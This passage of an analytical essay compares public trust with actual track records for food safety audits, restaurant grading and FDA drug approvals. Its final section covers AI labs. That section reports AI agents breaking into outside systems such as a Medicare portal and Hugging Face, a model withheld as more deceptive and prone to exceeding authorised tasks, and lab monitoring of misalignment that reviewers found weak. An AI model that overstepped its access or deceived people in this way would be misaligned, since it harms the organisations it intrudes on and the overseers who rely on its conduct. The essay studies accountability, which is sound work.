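This is a fair defence of the auditor, but it doesn't excuse anyone who treated the rating as proof that the peanuts were safe. Customers could have paid for surprise visits and a review of the test results. They made a similar mistake to internet users who thought TRUSTe's seal covered more than it did, but large food companies had the money and expertise to find out what the rating covered.

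Such cases still don't show how often audits fail. Powell and colleagues point out that nearly all food companies undergo audits or inspections, so almost any company behind an outbreak will have passed one. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether audit scores predict outbreaks. The closest evidence they cite, a study of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, found no difference in scores between restaurants with and without outbreaks.

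### Restaurant hygiene grades

Publishing inspection results should help people trust the right restaurants if the results reflect actual hygiene. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hygiene scores then rose and that customers responded more to differences in hygiene. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

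The law professor Daniel Ho was more critical of restaurant grading. His 2012 paper, *Fudging the Nudge*, examined over 700,000 inspections in ten parts of the US. In San Diego, almost every restaurant got an A. In New York, a restaurant's past results were a poor predictor of its next one, and resolving disputes over grades took time that inspectors could have used on more dangerous restaurants.

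Grade inflation makes even an honestly assigned grade nearly useless. If 90% of restaurants are clean and 99% get an A, an A can raise a customer's estimate of the chance that a restaurant is clean from 90% to at most 91%.

Ho later re-examined the fall in hospital admissions with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader. Their *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, published in 2019, found that the largest *Salmonella* outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. With better data, the 20% reduction did not hold up. The finding that customers paid attention to grades does not depend on the hospital data, so the grades could have changed where people ate without making them healthier.

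Many people also check the UK's food hygiene ratings, which run from 0 to 5. Shillitoe and colleagues report that 55% of people had checked a food business's rating in the past year, up from between 41% and 44% in earlier waves of the survey, and that the most common minimum rating people would accept was 4. Businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must display their rating, while those in England can choose not to display a bad one.

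People evidently use a record if it is simple and available when they make a decision. Whether the record improves their judgement depends on the quality of the inspections it is based on.

### American confidence in 2026

American trust in food oversight has fallen to a record low. In September, 47% of adults told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to ensure food safety (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' trust in the food safety net is spoiling*). The table adds earlier results from Food Safety News' *Polls Taken as Cyclospora Cases Passed 20,000 Show U.S. Food Safety Confidence* (2026).

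| Confident in the government on food safety | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 53% | 47% |
| Republicans | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Democrats | 74% | 48% | 30% |

The obvious explanation is *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea. ABC7 San Francisco's *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reports nearly 13,000 cases linked to contaminated lettuce. Laboratories confirmed nearly 20,000 cases nationwide from all sources, more than 16 times as many as in the same period of 2025. Better detection can raise case counts, but it is very unlikely to raise them that much in a year.

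The outbreak can explain only part of the decline. Confidence has fallen 21 points from 68% in 2019, and 15 of those points were lost by July 2025, before the outbreak began. Earlier food safety failures may account for some of that earlier drop. Food Fix's *Most Americans lack confidence in government’s food safety oversight* lists a huge recall of infant formula in 2022 and lead poisoning from applesauce in 2023, among others.

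It also can't explain why Republicans became eight points more confident during the year of the outbreak while Democrats became 18 points less confident. Democrats had real reasons to expect worse oversight, given layoffs at health agencies and fewer inspections of food producers abroad. The rise among Republicans is harder to justify from the record. As with AI regulation, many people seem to base their confidence on their opinion of the president.

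Asking a narrower question may reduce the effect of party affiliation. In a Quinnipiac poll about government oversight of food safety in general, Republicans were 45 points more confident than Democrats. In a CBS News and YouGov poll the same month about the Food and Drug Administration's ability to deal with the outbreak, the gap was 32 points. The polls had different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

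The outbreak probably changed most people's risk very little. Foodborne illness affects an estimated 48 million Americans a year, according to K-State Today's *What you don't know may hurt you* (2012). If laboratories confirmed only 3% of *Cyclospora* infections, roughly the share confirmed in the peanut outbreak, there were about 670,000 infections, or 1.4% of that total. A large outbreak can still be good evidence that regulators are failing to catch contaminated imports, even if food as a whole is about as safe as before.

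Democrats and Republicans differed less in their behaviour than in their opinions. Marler (2026) reports in *Americans have lost faith in our food safety system* that 81% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans had avoided certain foods in the past year because of a recall or official advice. Many Democrats were therefore acting on warnings from a system they had little confidence in. This is reasonable, because ignoring a correct warning can make someone seriously ill, whereas obeying a mistaken one only wastes some food. Coleman's rule implies that people need much less confidence in a regulator to act on its warnings than to rely on its assurances.

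## What people think drug approval means, and what it shows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, AI medical devices and most food. Since 1938 it has judged whether new drugs are safe, and since 1962 whether they work, so the outcomes of many of its decisions are now known. But many people who trust an approved drug are relying on the FDA for something it doesn't do.

### What approval means

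The medical researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 US adults in 2009, as part of an experiment published in 2011. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

The FDA later found similar confusion in its own survey of 1,744 adults, as Brennan (2019) reports in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals*. Only 25% understood that an approved drug won't necessarily help most people who take it, and 43% did not know that approved drugs may cause harm. The first two rows of the table come from Schwartz and Woloshin's survey and the rest from the FDA's.

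| What people believe | Share | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| It approves only extremely effective drugs | 39% | Approves drugs whose benefits outweigh their known risks, even if the benefits are small |
| It approves only drugs without serious side effects | 25% | Accepts serious side effects if the benefits are large enough |
| An approved drug will cure the condition | 18% | Also approves drugs that relieve symptoms or lower a risk |
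| It approves all over-the-counter drugs | 69% | Allows many of them without individual approval if they follow its published rules |
| It approves dietary supplements | 25% | Does not approve them before sale |
| It approves adverts for prescription drugs | 31% | Usually sees them only when they start running |

A drug can deserve approval even if most people who take it don't benefit. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack over five years from 2% to 1%. It prevents one heart attack for every 100 people who take it, and the other 99 would have had the same result without it. If the side effects are mild, the FDA should approve it. The drug also doesn't have to work better than the ones already on sale to be approved.

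*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA has traditionally expected at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, but its faster approval routes often allow fewer and shorter ones. Some of these trials measure only a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol, which is easier to track than the heart attacks it is meant to predict. The FDA can then approve a drug before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks.

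Someone who thinks approval means "extremely effective" may have the right amount of trust in the FDA's ability to weigh benefits and risks. But her trust lacks specificity, because it extends to how the drug compares with others, and the agency never made that comparison.

Some pharmacists also misunderstand what approval means, so patients who ask them may get a wrong answer. In *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% of those surveyed knew that an approved drug's benefits typically outweigh its harms, but only 58% knew that approval doesn't mean a drug is as effective as others. Only about 10% of the pharmacists approached took part, and those who didn't respond may have known less.

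### What a short explanation can do

Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether they could correct these misunderstandings. They offered people two pairs of invented drugs, all free, and randomly varied what people read before choosing.

Both drugs in the first pair lowered cholesterol, but only one had been shown to reduce heart attacks. Of the people given no explanation, 59% chose that drug, compared with 71% of those who read that nobody knew whether the other drug would help patients feel better or live longer. The drugs in the second pair treated heartburn equally well, but the FDA had approved one in 2001 and the other in 2009. Of the people given no explanation, 34% chose the older drug, compared with 53% of those who read that rare but serious side effects may emerge after a drug goes on sale. CBS News' *Puzzling pills* gives the wording of both explanations.

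A third group also received advice on which kind of drug to ask for, but chose no better than those who read only the explanation. People could evidently work out the right choice once they had the relevant fact, although 47% still picked the newer heartburn drug.

Schwartz and Woloshin thought such explanations might have reduced enthusiasm for the cholesterol drug Zetia and the painkiller Vioxx, according to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). They also acknowledged that the choices in their experiment were hypothetical. A patient in pain who has seen an advert and has a prescription for the drug may pay much less attention to a two-sentence warning.

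The explanations contained no criticism of the FDA, but they changed what people relied on its approval for. A person can learn that new drugs carry unknown risks and still think the agency does its job well.

### Safety problems found after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, found that 32% of 222 new drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010 later had a significant safety problem. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports 123 such events over a median of 11.7 years: 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

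Only three of the 222 drugs (1.4%) left the market over safety, so the 32% figure does not mean that the FDA wrongly approved that share of them. For most of the other drugs in that 32%, the new information changed who should take the drug or what doctors should watch for, and the benefits presumably still outweighed the risks for many patients. The figure is also not a miss rate, and like any count of incidents, it would rise if monitoring improved.

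Some of these problems would have been almost impossible to find earlier. The Hospitalist notes that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 users. A trial in which 1,000 people take it has about a 10% chance of seeing a case, and researchers could attribute a single case to chance. Once a million people take the drug, there will be about 100 cases.

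These judgments can remain hard even after a problem appears, as they did with the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri. Schwartz and Woloshin write in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* that the drug was quickly withdrawn after two cases of an unexpected and often fatal brain infection. It returned to the market once researchers had identified risk factors, but new cases then occurred in patients thought to be at low risk.

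A safety problem found after approval is evidence of a regulatory error only if the FDA had good reason to decide differently at the time, or if it reacted too slowly afterwards. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved close to a regulatory deadline had more safety problems, which might point to errors. Reviewers may have rushed to finish, but it may also be that drugs with the most doubtful evidence take until the deadline to review. Speed alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because drugs reviewed in under 200 days had safety problems at less than half the rate of drugs that took longer.

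Drugs approved on early evidence deserve more caution. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 (69%) later had some safety action. This figure isn't directly comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%, which counts only boxed warnings, safety communications and safety withdrawals, because most of the actions on the cancer drugs were ordinary new warnings. By the narrower count, at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had a problem, although the newest of these drugs had been on sale for only a few years.

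The benefits of these drugs were less certain than their safety. Of the 52 initial approvals, 33 became full approvals, eight were still waiting, and 11 ended in withdrawal, compared with two withdrawals over safety. Accelerated approval gives patients a drug before its benefit is certain, so some withdrawals are expected. A patient who thinks the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs won't know she has accepted that uncertainty.

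### Vioxx and OxyContin

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In that trial, about 1.5 of every 100 people on Vioxx had such an event each year, compared with 0.8 on a placebo. In a six-month trial with 500 people in each group, those rates would produce about four events on Vioxx and two on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

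The original approval is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, but the FDA's conduct in the following years is harder to defend. In 2000 a much larger trial found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA did not get information about the heart risk added to the label until April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale for more than two years after that.

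The labelling of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that the FDA approved in 1995, is a clearer error. The label said that the tablets' slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. The manufacturer, Purdue, had no trial showing this, and users could defeat the slow release by crushing the tablets. The FDA removed the claim and added a boxed warning in 2001. Reviewers could have seen that the claim lacked evidence when they approved the label, without waiting for a million patients to take the drug.

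Counting later safety problems would treat Vioxx and OxyContin alike, even though only OxyContin's label was clearly a mistake when the FDA approved it.

### The cost of approving too slowly

Delaying a good drug also harms people, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Suppose a new drug would save 2,000 lives a year, and the FDA could require another year of testing. The testing has a 10% chance of revealing a hidden danger that would otherwise kill 5,000 people. On average, the delay would save 500 lives and lose about 2,000. It would save more lives than it lost only if the chance of finding the danger were above 40%.

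A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the resulting faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn over safety was 56,000 years. The first figure was converted from economic gains, so it is much less certain than a count of survivors would be. Neither figure counts harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Still, people who judge the FDA only by the dangerous drugs it let through would miss a large part of its record.

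### Carpenter on the FDA's reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence depends on its reputation as well as its legal powers. Companies plan their research around what they expect the agency to demand, doctors rely on its approvals, and regulators abroad have copied its methods.

Much of that reputation goes back to thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative without better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. The agency became known as the public's protector, and in 1962 Congress strengthened its powers.

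In Carpenter's account, the FDA has to protect its reputation with several audiences. Scientists judge its technical skill, companies and courts judge whether it follows procedure, and patients judge whether it protects them and gets them useful drugs. Approving a dangerous drug is a very public mistake that is hard to reverse, so reviewers have a reason to wait for more evidence. Organised patients can push for faster access. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists made the victims of delay visible, and the FDA sped up access to experimental treatments. Carpenter's earlier research also found faster approval for diseases with richer patient groups and more press coverage.

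As with private certifiers, reputation encourages careful work mainly where an audience can see the result. The public's misunderstanding of approval probably makes this problem worse. If people think approved drugs have no serious side effects, every new warning looks to them like a failure, even when the original decision was sound. The agency could then protect its reputation by approving drugs too slowly or hesitating to issue warnings, either of which would harm patients.

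### Why trust in the FDA has fallen

Trust in the FDA has dropped since 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% of adults were confident that the FDA provides trustworthy public health information, down from 73% in September 2024. The share who were "very confident" fell from 23% to 11%. Ipsos' *Facing rising health insurance costs, Americans support increased government spending* (2026) shows trust in the agency falling from 60% in December 2024 to 52% in October 2025. In Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025), the share rating the FDA's work excellent or good fell seven points in a year to a record low.

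None of these questions is about whether the FDA approves the right drugs, and its drug record can hardly explain the change. Safety problems take years to appear, so nobody can yet know how well the approvals of 2025 will turn out. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

People may instead be reacting to how the agencies are run. In a spring 2026 poll (de Beaumont Foundation, 2026), 68% thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health agencies' recommendations too much, and 60% thought the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. If they are right, that is a good reason to expect worse decisions later. But these complaints concern all the federal health agencies, and many respondents were probably thinking of changes to vaccine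 advice, which is mainly the job of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The public distinguishes the health agencies' leaders from their staff. In another Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, in February 2026, 67% were confident in the agencies' career scientists and 43% in their leaders. Confidence in the FDA itself was 62%. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May, according to NPR's *What to know about Dr. Heidi Overton* (2026). By August, confidence in the FDA was 59%, a change within the margin of error. This is a weak test of whether leadership affects confidence, since many people may not know who ran the FDA, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary above Makary, stayed in office.

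Polls by the health research organisation KFF (2026) show how differently the two parties have moved.

| Share who trust the FDA | 2023, on vaccines | April 2025, on vaccines | Mid-2026, on health generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86% | 67% | 52% |
| Republicans | 42% | 52% | 56% |

The last column is based on a broader question, so part of the later change may be due to wording. The first two columns are based on the same question, and the parties moved in opposite directions, as they did on AI regulation. KFF's *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA* attributes the rise among Republicans to "partisan tribalism". Gallup found similar shifts in agency ratings after Trump first took office and after Biden did.

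Party loyalty doesn't explain everything, though. In the surveys by Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), Republicans' confidence in the CDC and FDA rose only a quarter as much as Democrats' confidence fell. The two changes should have been about equal if people simply trusted whichever agencies their own party ran. Gallup's comparison with 2019, when Trump was also president, is stronger evidence. Democrats rated every agency covered in both years lower in 2025, and Republicans rated only one higher, so something besides the president's party had lowered opinions of government agencies in the meantime.

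Some of the fall also came before the new leaders took over. In a poll that ended six days before Trump's inauguration, KFF (2025) found that 53% trusted the FDA to make the right health recommendations, down from 65% in June 2023. But Annenberg's figures were stable until September 2024. Both results could be right if trust fell just after the November election, when people already knew who would be in charge. Otherwise, the two questions must measure different things.

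A general loss of faith in medicine is a less likely explanation. People's confidence in their own doctors and other health care providers barely changed in Annenberg's surveys, from 88% in September 2024 to 87% in August 2026. But distrust spread to other public bodies. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that trust in state health departments fell by 14 points in a year and trust in local ones by 12, although the new federal leaders don't run them.

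Recent changes in public trust seem to follow party and leadership much more closely than the safety of approved drugs. The parties differ less when pollsters ask about narrower tasks. In April 2025, 46% of adults told KFF they had at least some confidence in agencies like the CDC and FDA to ensure that prescription drugs are safe and effective, with similar shares in both parties. A year later, 36% were confident that the FDA acts independently of outside interests, and the share was no more than about 40% in any party.

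Only three of Downing and colleagues' 222 drugs left the market over safety, but we can't conclude from the 46% figure that the public's mistrust is cynical, because we don't know what the other 54% think ensuring safety would involve. Some may know about OxyContin's label and doubt the FDA's judgement for good reason. Others may expect drugs without serious side effects, a standard no regulator could meet. A pollster could separate these groups by asking people in the same survey what they think approval means and how much they trust the FDA to carry it out.

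## The track record of AI labs and their outside evaluators

AI labs have a much shorter track record than drug regulators, whose past decisions researchers can check going back decades. The labs made most of their public safety promises after 2022, and much of the evidence on how well they oversee their own models comes from 2026, when their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computer systems. We can ask whether a lab keeps its promises, whether its claims about risk prove accurate, how quickly it reports incidents, and whether it holds back a model that fails its tests. Outside evaluators check some of this work, but their own records are also short.

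### Promises

Sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments that the White House drew up in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) broke the commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on what it had published. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

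Companies got no credit for commitments they kept but didn't disclose. Wang and colleagues defend this because the companies made the commitments publicly and say they favour transparency. That is fair for most of the commitments, but less so for securing model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help a thief. A score of zero on that commitment means that outsiders have no evidence of good security, which is a reason to withhold trust but doesn't show that the company is careless.

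The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the White House commitments. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. In the July edition, the panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows three of those areas. "Existential safety" mainly covers a company's plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

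| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | F | D |
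| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate small differences. A C+ seems to require a score of 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, because they combine technical testing with governance and transparency. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its score by publishing more without making any model safer. Answering the institute's survey also gives the panel more information. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the December edition.

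In the month the July index appeared, the two labs with the best grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, both admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This doesn't necessarily discredit the index, because these labs may look harder for incidents and publish more of what they find, or their models may be more capable. But a parent choosing a chatbot shouldn't take a C+ to mean that a lab has few accidents.

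Scorecards can also overstate a lab's reliability when it withdraws promises. A lab that breaks two of its ten promises has kept 80% of them, but if it withdraws those two first, it has kept 100% of the rest. The index's reviewers did check for this, and according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development.

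The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risk as its models improve, no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also lists decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very strictly. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Flexibility may be a good reason to change a policy, but the public can't rely much on a promise to stop if the lab can remove it before it applies.

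Other promises are too vague to break. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman assured senators of "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems". That statement could still be true after any number of break-ins. Anthropic has so far kept a more specific promise. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and about a month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it.

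### Claims about risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting in ways their developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice.

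Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

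The agreement supports trusting what Anthropic said about the models it had in July, but the criticisms give reason to doubt the same methods for later models. A model's limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. A few months without a catastrophe won't settle the disagreement, because they are very weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event.

Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its own research is easier to check, and it matters because a lab whose models improve quickly has less time to find their faults. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely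 too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Since 1.97 is less than two, Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that indicator. But Anthropic did not mention the doubt, and a reader would probably have imagined a figure well below two. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

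### Reporting incidents

The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaches the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
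| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| By 24 September | The prime minister has criticised OpenAI in public | 97 |

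The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days and the Australian government for nine. The first 54 days raise doubts about OpenAI's competence, because it apparently didn't know what its own agent had done. To its credit, it then found the breach by reviewing billions of past runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency. When it did, it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

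OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information. If it read none, the delay did little direct harm, but the agency could not check this for itself during those weeks. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI took too long. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been affected.

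OpenAI's handling of an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is more mixed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI did not notice the July attack for a week, by which time Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. However, OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, as did two outside organisations that had investigated the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Labs seldom let outsiders publish their own account of an embarrassing failure. Forlini notes that important details were still missing, and two weeks later Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites than OpenAI had disclosed.

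The clearest evidence against OpenAI's openness comes from an incident in which its agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. Outside researchers published the story in early September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Outsiders need to know how often incidents happen, and a lab that can leave out any it considers similar to earlier ones will make its problems look rarer than they are.

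Calcalist reports that OpenAI conceded its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI promised its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover these events, so for now labs largely decide for themselves what to report.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A high count could mean that a lab's agents misbehave more often or that the lab finds and discloses more of their misbehavior, so comparing OpenAI with its rivals would require searching every lab's records in the same way.

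Anthropic's disclosures were also incomplete at first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests before reporting three break-ins on 30 July. In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It disclosed this break-in on 9 September, roughly eight months after it happened, and says it has notified everyone affected. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both labs had to expand their first accounts.

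Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious. This was a little like a seeded test, because Anthropic could check whether the new search found the four incidents it already knew about. But a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that nothing remains. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the search may be worse at finding other kinds. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review, which suggests that such reviews can help before the evaluator has read anything.

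A lab judges its own case too early if it calls an incident an operational mistake before anyone has assessed the model's behaviour. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The tests were misconfigured, since the models had been told they had no internet access when they did. But Anthropic later retreated from this explanation, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

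### Releases stopped and training paused

A lab's willingness to hold back a model is strong evidence of good oversight, because it costs the lab money. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

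The decision supports trust in OpenAI, but how strongly depends on how likely a careless lab was to make the same decision. Suppose we think OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful lab would shelve such a model 90% of the time. If a careless lab would do so only 10% of the time, the news should raise our estimate that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 90%. But the decision came days after the Australian prime minister's public rebuke, when even a careless lab had good reason to avoid another scandal. If a careless lab under that pressure would have shelved the model half the time, our estimate should rise only to 64%.

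We also can't calculate OpenAI's miss rate from one model that it stopped. We would need to know how many models it released after they failed a serious test, and only OpenAI could tell us that. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, which may have been enough time to fix the faults. But Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is generally hard to tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on alignment tests.

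OpenAI also paused training twice. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

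OpenAI went eleven days without training its best models, a significant setback for a lab in a close race, and changed its procedures as a result. That supports trust in its willingness to act. But the second pause followed another containment failure only about a month after the first pause began, so the earlier changes evidently weren't enough. Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of oversight, because OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public had the model.

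Some critics thought OpenAI should have stopped sooner. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in July that AI safety experts believed the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed the company's own red lines. OpenAI draws those lines and decides whether a model has crossed them, so outsiders can't settle such a dispute.

### Who pays the evaluators

Like auditors under Gujarat's new rules, some AI evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they check. But generally no third party assigns them to a lab or repeats part of their work.

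METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Its funders are mainly foundations and individuals, and it earns a little from technical work for the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one lab. It does accept free use of the labs' models, which it needs for its tests.

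Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR also had only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

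The financial part of the argument is weaker. Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits being unable to prove that anyone intended the money for METR. Other evaluators have more direct funding links. Epoch AI tests and compares models, and its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. A donor who holds shares in a lab may still want honest criticism of it, but the public would more easily believe this of a donor with no stake in the result.

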